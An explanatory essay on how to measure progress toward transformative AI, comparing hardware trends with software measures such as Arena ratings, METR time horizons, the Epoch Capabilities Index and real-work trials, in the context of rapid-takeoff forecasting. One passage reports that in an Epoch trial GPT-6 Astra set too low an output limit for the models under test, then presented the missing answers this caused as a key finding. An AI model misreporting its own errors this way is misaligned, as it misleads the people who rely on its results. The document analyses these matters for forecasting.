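# Measuring progress toward transformative AI by software effectiveness or by hardware capability

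## What is measured, and what would count as a rapid takeoff

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Systems that did most of the world's research and office work and changed how fast economies grow would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it played. Nobody can directly measure how far away transformative AI is, so researchers track quantities they expect to change as it gets closer. Some track how well AI software performs, and others track the capability of the hardware it runs on.

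The choice matters to anyone worried about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is rapid if it takes months or less and slow if it takes many years. For example, it would be rapid if a system matched an ordinary engineer in January and outperformed the best engineering firms by June. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used different categories in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that set many of the terms of this debate. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's summary of the book's fourth chapter for an online reading group she ran in autumn 2014. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, judged it still plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant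 actors within days or weeks.

Software effectiveness is how well AI systems do tasks, as judged by people or measured on scales built from human performance. An example is the share of machine-translated letters that a bilingual clerk would send unchanged. Computing capacity is how much computation hardware can do, which depends on its speed, memory, communication, price and energy use. A data centre gains capacity if its new chips do twice as many operations a second for the same electricity bill, even if no one runs AI on them.

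Some hardware can also change after it leaves the factory. In hardware-level learning, a chip changes its stored connection strengths while it runs. A chip in a doorbell camera, for example, might learn to recognise a new neighbour without help from a data centre. Reconfigurable hardware has circuits or links that people or software can rewire. The usual example is the field-programmable gate array, which an engineer can set up as a video decoder and later as a network switch.

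Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's score with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute combines hardware and software by multiplying physical computation by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory with three times the computation and twice the efficiency has six times the effective compute. This single figure is convenient, but it does not show which factor changed.

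### Inputs and outputs

Chips, money and researchers are inputs to AI progress, so computing capacity is an input measure. Software effectiveness is an output measure because it tracks what AI systems do, such as translating a letter or winning at chess. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to classify because it is an output of one round of research and an input to the next.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared long-run data on inputs and outputs. For inputs, they estimated the US stock of computing equipment from official investment and depreciation figures, and counted people in computer-science occupations. For outputs, they used papers, patents, chess ratings, language and image benchmarks, and their own index built from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. Nearly all of these measures grew exponentially, but at very different rates. Computing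 resources doubled about every two years, papers and patents about every ten, and the machine-learning benchmarks and chess ratings every two and a half to three.

Their explanation of the gap is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ is computing capital, $L$ is the number of researchers and $A$ is a general productivity term. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to computing. Douglas and Verstyuk took its value from the accounts of American research and development organisations rather than fitting it to the AI data. About 80 percent of value added in those organisations goes to staff, which leaves $\alpha$ at about 0.20. If computing doubles while the number of researchers stays fixed, output rises by a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or about 15 percent. Doubling output therefore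 takes five doublings of computing, or ten years at two years per doubling.

This works well for papers and patents and less well for benchmarks, which have grown much faster than the formula implies. Part of the gap may come from the input series, because the calculation assumes that AI research uses a constant share of all computing. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt that assumption, because the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. They also warn that a few decades of annual figures make a small sample. Even so, computing doubled every two years while one output doubled every ten years and another every three, so the growth of an output can't be inferred directly from the growth of an input.

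### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom's account of takeoff also ties an input to an output, in one line:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to get more intelligence out of that effort. Bostrom thought human organisations have high recalcitrance, because a vast amount of work goes into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. He thought hardware for AI might have low recalcitrance, because a project can buy more machines. He found the recalcitrance of algorithms hard to judge, but thought it could be very low if only one last insight were missing.

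He expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. He expected it to rise faster after what he called crossover, the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Grace applied the idea to Google. If the company makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time. The next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as it would have, which is feedback but far short of crossover.

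Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that nobody could rule out a slow one. Grace was not persuaded, and she made a rough check of the claim that more effort brings faster progress. She compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose sharply around 1980, with several indicators of the technology's improvement and found surprisingly little relation between them, though she presented this as only one example. Another participant responded with the example of genome sequencing, where heavy funding came before a steep fall in cost.

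Another objection in the same discussion concerned the form of the equation. Bostrom first says that the rate of change in intelligence rises with effort and falls with difficulty (recalcitrance), which is hard to dispute. He then writes the rate as effort divided by recalcitrance, and this choice affects the predicted growth. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies its own effort in proportion to its intelligence, the quotient gives steady exponential growth. But suppose progress depends on the square root of effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. More effort still brings faster progress, as Bostrom's verbal description requires, but intelligence now grows roughly with the square of time, and its growth rate falls every year.

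The equation always holds if recalcitrance is defined as whatever value balances it, and Grace's restatement of the argument marks the equation as true by definition. It then predicts nothing until someone measures recalcitrance independently, which is roughly what later estimates of the returns to software research attempt. The left-hand side also needs a unit, because the choice of unit determines whether a given history looks exponential or flat. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer is twice as smart as another if it extracts twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some fixed amount if it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

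### Level, growth rate and change in growth rate

Three properties of a trend matter for takeoff in different ways: its level (the quantity's current value), its growth rate (how long the quantity takes to double) and the change in its growth rate (whether the doubling time is getting shorter).

The level of a measure matters if something happens at a threshold, such as crossover. Levels sometimes jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found ten events that each put some measure more than a hundred years ahead of its previous trend. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead in explosive force per kilogram, but they were not clearly an advance in explosive force per dollar, so whether there was a jump depends on the measure. A jump in level also need not change the rate of progress afterward.

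A quantity that doubles every 12 months has a constant growth rate, while one whose first doubling takes 12 months and whose later doublings each take three quarters as long as the one before (9 months, then 6.75, and so on) has a rising growth rate.

| Size relative to the start | Steady series reaches it in month | Accelerating series reaches it in month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 24 | 21 |
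| 8 times | 36 | 27.75 |
| 16 times | 48 | 32.8 |
| 1,024 times | 120 | 45.3 |
| about 1 million times | 240 | 47.8 |

The doubling times in the second series sum to $12/(1-0.75) = 48$ months, so mathematically the quantity becomes infinite in month 48, when the steady series has grown sixteenfold. No real quantity can become infinite, so the pattern must break by then, but it is unclear how much the quantity will grow first.

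The table also shows that the warning comes late. In the first year, doubling times alone do not distinguish the two series. In month 21 the accelerating series is at 4 and the steady one is at about 3.4, a gap that a measurement error of one fifth could hide. The difference becomes clear only around month 28, when more than half of the 48 months have passed.

*Superintelligence Reading Group*, the opening discussion in Grace's series, describes an accelerating trend that later broke. For a few thousand years, the world economy's growth rate seems to have risen roughly in proportion to the economy's size. Extrapolating from the thousand years before 1950 would have predicted an infinite economy before the end of the twentieth century, but growth after 1950 fell below that curve. A rising growth rate is therefore the pattern to look for, but it may not last.

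A steady exponential is still weaker evidence. Each doubling takes as long as the last, so extrapolating the trend gives no date at which growth should explode. The price of computation has fallen more or less exponentially for decades without a takeoff. A single change in growth rate is also not the kind of acceleration shown in the table. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an estimate that the computation used to train milestone AI systems doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. That change is large, but it is one step from one exponential to another, and a burst of spending could produce it.

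A steady exponential is still not reassuring. If the doubling time is short enough, steady growth is already rapid: a quantity that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Slower exponential growth can bring AI to the level at which feedback drives progress, and data from years when people did nearly all of the work would reveal little about what comes next. Forecasting that requires an explanation of what produces the trend, as well as the trend itself.

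### The two views in 2014

One view favors tracking software effectiveness, because transformative AI will matter through what it does, and people can check what it does. The other favors tracking hardware, because computation is easier to count than intelligence and limits what any software can do, and because a machine able to learn and rewire itself might improve in ways that no test of today's software would reveal. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, on forecasting AI, contains a clear early statement of the first view. One participant proposed measuring how well object-recognition and face-recognition programs worked and plotting the results over time. Another coined the word "intelligometry" for a science of tests that both people and machines would take, scored on a logarithmic scale because the gaps in performance are so large. He estimated that a smartphone processor multiplied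 eight-digit numbers a billion times as fast as a person, while a rescue robot got through an unfamiliar building at perhaps a hundredth of a firefighter's speed.

The hardware view was also present, but less developed. Grace listed measuring trends in computation among projects worth doing, along with finding out how much of past progress came from hardware and how much from software. One enthusiast for learning and rewirable hardware thought that IBM's brain-inspired SyNAPSE chip, which ran on 70 milliwatts, was a better route to AI than quantum computing. Another remark was that an AI running on configurable hardware could optimise the hardware as well as its own code. These remarks were reasons to expect faster progress rather than proposals for how to measure it.

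Both approaches met doubts straight away. The reading for the forecasting session included an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought that extrapolating hardware would probably fail because software seemed to be the bottleneck, and that software progress was uneven and hard to measure well. The inventor of intelligometry worried that a weak system scoring 10 percent on a hard exam by guessing could improve tenfold in real understanding with little change in its score. In the opening discussion, someone calculated that a machine running at the physical limit of efficiency on the brain's 20 watts could do about $10^{21}$ operations a second, compared with an estimated $10^{14}$ for the brain, but added that the machine's intelligence could not be inferred from this figure.

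## The case for judging software by what people find it can do

AI affects the world through tasks such as fixing a program, drafting a contract or planning an experiment. If transformation comes from such work, researchers should measure progress by the work AI does, whatever mix of chips, code, data and money produced it.

With this approach, people can give each year's best software the same tasks and compare the results, so they don't need a formula like Douglas and Verstyuk's to get from inputs to outputs.

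The mix of inputs also keeps changing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises research for governments, found that gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One such technique lets the model use more computation for intermediate steps before it answers. A test of the finished system captures the resulting gain. An analyst who counted only the computation used in training would miss it, and one who looked only for better algorithms would miss the extra computation behind it.

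An employer hands a task to AI when the result is good enough to use, and the surest way to find out is to try. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, proposed regularly trying AI on tasks that people do at work and tracking how much it improves. He accepted that the judgements are subjective, but thought that benchmarks were all running into the same bottlenecks. He then tried AI on his own job, and it failed every task, though he expected that to change before the end of the decade.

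Researchers have found several ways to turn such judgements into numbers. An easy one is to ask someone which of two answers they prefer. It takes far more work to give AI a real assignment and mark the result as a manager would.

### From votes to ratings

On Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor picks the better response. A single vote is weak evidence, because tastes differ and the request may happen to suit one model. With many thousands of votes, the site can look for the set of ratings that makes the whole record of wins and losses most probable. The formula is essentially the one behind chess ratings:

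$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings. If A wins 55 of 100 votes against B, the record fits best when A stands 35 points higher. That is the gap between two real models in Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison of the leading systems that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in September 2026. On Arena's web-development ranking GPT-6 Astra had 1,797 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 1,762, so

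$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-35/400}} \approx 0.55$$

A visitor who asked both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 for a web page would prefer GPT-6 Astra's about 11 times in 20. This lead is narrow, and Fable 5.1 was ahead on several other tests in the same comparison.

Ratings can also link models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 64 percent of the time and B beats C 64 percent of the time, each gap is 100 points, and the formula predicts that A beats C 76 percent of the time. Chains like this put new models on the same scale as models that nobody uses any more. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction. Votes also reflect what people liked at the time, which may differ from what would have proved correct or useful later.

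Measures based on people's judgements can also reach a limit. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of recent publications, reports that American adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71 percent of the time. For models released in 2025 or later, the figure was 54 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so this measure can barely register further improvement, however large.

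### Timing the work

The time horizon uses a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that have a clear test of success. It pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, notes which attempts succeed, and fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task:

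$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and METR adjusts $h$ and $\beta$ until the curve matches a model's record. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. The size of $\beta$ determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

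On this curve, a hypothetical model with a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.6 has a 23 percent chance of completing a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer than its horizon. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes. If the curve still held at 99 percent, that horizon would be only 18 seconds. The claim that a model can do an hour's work therefore means something very different to an employer who can check and retry than to one who needs the job done right the first time.

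Differences in the required success rate also explain why figures from the same months can look inconsistent. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was more than five hours. Much of the gap is probably because "reliably" implies a success rate higher than 50 percent.

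The first four values in the following table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two are later estimates.

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
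| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, which is a little over eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. METR's fits in January 2026 gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon, so the trend does not depend on using a 50 percent success rate.

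The figures are less precise than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the older and newer rows are not quite comparable. The last row is even less reliable. A curve can locate the point of 50 percent success only if there are enough tasks on both sides of it, and METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said the resulting figures were not robust. The best-known measure of AI progress in human terms therefore stopped giving usable readings in the spring of 2026, because too few of its tasks were hard enough for the newest models.

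### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks meet the same fate within a few years. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare models even when no single test covers them all. Each model gets one number for general capability, $C$. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $a$, which reflects how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is another S-shaped curve:

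$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

For example, a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 would give a model at 130 an expected score of 12 percent, one at 140 a score of 50 percent and one at 150 a score of 88 percent. Between 160 and 170, the score would rise only from 98 percent to almost 100. The benchmark therefore separates models well only in the middle of its range.

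Epoch estimates the difficulties from the scores by fitting all the models and benchmarks together, which is possible because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. Schools could compare exams in the same way. If one class sat papers A and B and another sat B and C, their marks on B would make it possible to compare the difficulty of A and C, even though no pupil sat both. Similarly, an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale through a chain of models and tests that connects them.

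The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch sets both by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score of 160 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A 10-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope over time indicates faster progress.

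The index leaves out preference ratings like Arena's because every score it uses must lie between 0 and 1. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be scored, and a specialized model may score low despite being excellent in its field. Some results come from developers, who may report only their best ones. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce that bias, but it can't fully correct for developers who tune models to well-known benchmarks. Index values also shift slightly whenever new data are added. In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian statistical model, which treats each score as a range of more and less likely values, to estimate uncertainty better.

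Scores have risen steeply, from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, two points ahead of Fable 5.1, though another Epoch page gives its score as 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

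Those rates agree well with METR's. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The horizon would therefore double every four months at 15 points a year, and every seven or eight months at 8 points. These doubling times are close to what METR found for recent models and for its full series, respectively. The agreement is reassuring because the ECI draws on many kinds of test. But the two measures cover many of the same models, and their makers didn't calibrate either one against anything outside AI, so a bias common to test-like tasks would affect both.

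A single number also hides how uneven a model is. Epoch calculates separate indices for some fields, and Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Anyone worried about AI speeding up AI research would care more about the software engineering score than the overall one.

### Trials on real work

Epoch also tests models on the work of its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. They gave six leading models tasks from five categories of regular work at the institute, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The researchers marked the results against a rubric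 of the requirements they would apply to a colleague.

In October 2026 the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A task counts as fit for automation only at 100 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. The 65 percent may also overstate how close the models were, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under test could produce, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from, but it produced a chart with so much information that it was hard to read.

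The newest models did not pass either. On 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong (2026) gave results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met the employee standard, including the two that topped the ECI. Leading on benchmarks therefore does not imply that a model can replace an employee, even in a job that is largely writing, coding and analysis at a computer.

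AI did improve on tasks below that bar, though. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks as AI masters them also holds the average down. If the researchers continue, the average could stay at 65 percent for years while AI takes over one task after another.

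The Remote Labor Index samples a wider market, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. People at the Center for AI Safety compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. When the index came out, the best agent managed 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; The Decoder reports 16.1 percent. The newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, so the models themselves account for only part of the rise. That split doesn't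 matter to someone tracking how much work gets done, because the client gets the finished project either way.

How fast AI seems to advance also depends on which kinds of work testers choose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by each industry's share of the economy, because AI's effects are unevenly spread. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, including chip design, biology and AI research itself, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A sample in proportion to the economy seems better for forecasting the effect on employment, but their choice makes more sense for forecasting takeoff, because a few thousand AI researchers and chip designers have far more influence on the next generation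 of AI than their share of the workforce suggests.

The measure should also include cost, since people have little reason to hand work to a system that costs more than a person. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. It also says the model beat GPT-6 Astra, which it released two and a half months earlier, by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures, reported in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. If the figures are roughly right, the fall in cost was a bigger change than the rise in score.

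Some people judge a model by using it for a while. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked whether Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answered "almost". He had asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. The model worked out how to control the lights from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games, which worked on the first try. He still found areas where it fell well behind people, and noted that these gaps had become harder to describe now that simple errors were no longer the main problem. His verdict is compatible with Hong's, which was about whether anyone could leave the model to do a particular job rather than how much it could do.

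### If the trends continue

Preference ratings are the least informative about takeoff. If the best model's rating rises by 100 points every year, each year's best model beats the previous year's 64 percent of the time. Growing yearly margins would suggest acceleration, at least in how much people like the answers, but no rating corresponds to an AI that can run a laboratory.

Time horizons are easier to interpret. The table below starts from a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 and extends the trend to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

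| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50 percent success | One-year tasks at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's fit since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months (close to the later estimates) | spring 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days (METR's fit since 2019) | January 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates assume that 16 hours was the true value rather than a lower limit, and that success on METR's tidy software tasks carries over to longer and messier ones. Hong's results are a reason to doubt the second assumption. Even if we take the trend at face value, doubling every four months would take AI from week-long tasks to year-long ones in a little under two years, which is slower than a rapid takeoff but much faster than a slow one. The ECI trend is similar. At 15 points a year, the best model of September 2027 would be about as far above GPT-6 Astra as GPT-6 Astra was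 above GPT-5.

A rapid takeoff would probably need the trend to keep speeding up, which is easily confused with a one-time increase in slope like the one Epoch dates to April 2024. Ten doublings from 16 hours would bring the horizon to about eight working years. They would take 75 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven and a half months, and 40 months at one every four months. If the first took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, all ten would take 26 months, and the tenth would take under seven weeks. A single change of method, such as letting models compute for longer before they answer, could produce a one-time rise in slope, but doublings would keep getting shorter only if whatever was driving them kept getting stronger.

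Progress on both METR's time horizon and the ECI sped up once, in about 2024, and has been fairly steady since. METR's three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days look like continuing acceleration, but they come from overlapping periods. The fit since 2019 includes all the models in the other two, so a single break around 2024 would be enough to produce the same sequence. Separate periods make a better test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 the horizon doubled about every 89 days, and from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 it doubled about every 104, or closer to 88 if METR's correction took the full 20 percent off GPT-5's score. The ECI shows no second break either. If its slope had risen by another 90 percent, the best score would have gained about 28 points a year, but it gained 16 or 17 in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

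Acceleration could still be continuing, but too gently to detect. In the example where doubling times shorten by 10 percent, the horizon after one year would be only about a third longer than on the steady path, and METR's correction alone moved some values by a fifth. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and these series don't rule out any of the three.

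A steady trend in quality could also cause a sudden change in how much work AI takes over. Suppose a job has 20 requirements that must all be met, and, for simplicity, that the AI meets each one independently. If it meets each requirement 80 percent of the time, about 1 percent of its work is acceptable. That share rises to 12 percent if it meets each one 90 percent of the time, 36 percent at 95, and 82 percent at 99. The jump in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 15.8 percent may be the start of a similar rise. If so, employers could hand over a large share of computer work within a year or two while the ECI kept rising in a straight line.

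## Whether scales based on human judgement can show acceleration

All measures of software effectiveness depend on people at some point, whether they vote on answers, time the tasks or mark the finished work. Their mistakes don't necessarily distort a trend. If managers always thought AI saved them twice as many hours as it did, their estimates would be too high but would still grow at the right rate. The trend becomes misleading if the relative size of the mistake changes over time, or if one unit at the top of a scale means something different from one unit at the bottom.

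### How well people judge the help they get

In the first half of 2025, METR compared how programmers thought AI affected their productivity with how it actually did. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

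Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then settled whether they could use AI for that job. They could for 136 of the 246 jobs, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined every job in advance, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. The researchers then estimated

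$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

A value of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time. The estimate was +0.19, so the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. (The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the jobs that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the estimate corrects for that.) The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had only a description of the trial, predicted average savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

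The programmers had a fair idea which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the real times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which perhaps made it feel faster.

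Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from experts working on huge projects they know well, and AI may already have helped people with new or unfamiliar code. Still, a survey of these programmers in early 2025 would have recorded a large gain in productivity from AI when their productivity had actually fallen.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning ten took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). For the returning group, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would have gone from 119 minutes with AI in the first trial to 82 in the second. But METR considers this very weak evidence about the size of the change, because the trial was missing many of the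 people and jobs that AI helped most. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first job had taken.

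The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) suggests how much such gaps could matter. The second trial's overall speedup rises from about 6 percent to about 20 percent under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect.

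These results are a good reason to distrust people's impressions of usefulness, but a weaker reason to distrust clocks and marking schemes. Becker and colleagues found the error by recording working times, and METR's time horizon doesn't depend on anyone feeling that AI helps. The second trial shows a different problem. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will be willing to work without it, so the cases in which AI helps most drop out of the comparison. A yearly series of such trials could understate the gains by more each time and hide an acceleration. Two trials couldn't reveal an acceleration anyway, because they give only one rate of change, and it takes at least three comparable readings to tell whether the rate has risen.

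### The unit and the shape of the curve

Even accurate readings can look like acceleration on one scale and a slowdown on another. The table compares two steps between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on METR's 50 percent time horizon.

| Step | Epoch index | Horizon in minutes | Horizon in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (29 months) | +24.2 points | about +210 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (6 months) | +5.6 points | about +505 | 1.7 |
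| Second step relative to the first | 0.23 times | 2.4 times | 0.29 times |
| Monthly rate relative to the first step | 1.1 times | about 12 times | 1.4 times |

The second step is less than a quarter the size of the first in index points but more than twice its size in minutes. It also took much less time, so acceleration has to be judged by progress per month, shown in the last row. That rate hardly rose in index points, rose by about 40 percent in doublings, and rose about twelvefold in minutes.

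The GPT-5 figure also predates METR's correction of up to 20 percent, while the Opus 4.6 figure follows it. The correction was smaller for earlier models, and METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as its tasks became too easy. If the correction cut GPT-5's horizon by the full 20 percent, to 171 minutes, the two steps would be 5.6 and 2.1 doublings. The monthly rate in doublings would then have risen by nearly 80 percent instead of 40, so the correction alone would roughly double the apparent acceleration.

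Whether the index shows acceleration depends on how it is scaled. About five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so one could equally well plot $2^{C/5}$, where $C$ is the index score. If GPT-4 is set to 1 on this new scale, GPT-5 is at about 29 and Opus 4.6 at about 62. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is now larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The benchmark scores and the order of the models are the same on both scales, so they can't determine which scale is right.

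In 2026 critics generalized this, arguing that AI capability has no good vertical axis. Claims about acceleration need a scale with equal intervals, like Celsius, on which one degree is the same rise in temperature at 5 degrees and at 50. Exam marks lack this property. A pupil who goes from 40 to 60 has improved, but the marks alone can't show whether she improved as much as one who went from 60 to 80. Epoch gets its intervals by assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve. Another curve might fit about as well but space the models differently.

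Minutes have a true zero and equal intervals, but these are minutes of human work, and people often need many times longer for a problem that is only somewhat harder. If time rises with difficulty in this way, a model that improved in equal steps would lengthen its horizon exponentially. Treating minutes as capability also has the odd implication that Claude Opus 4.6 added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. On METR's corrected figures, its horizon was 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier.

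The argument also casts doubt on the speed-up of 2024, which appears in both series. Many of the benchmarks released around then tested mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, where the newest models were strongest, and they separated good models from mediocre ones more sharply than older tests did. METR's collection likewise combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate models more sharply. If models moved to the sharper tests at about the same time in both series, both curves could bend upward without any change in the pace of AI progress. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility makes the agreement between the two series weaker evidence of a real speed-up.

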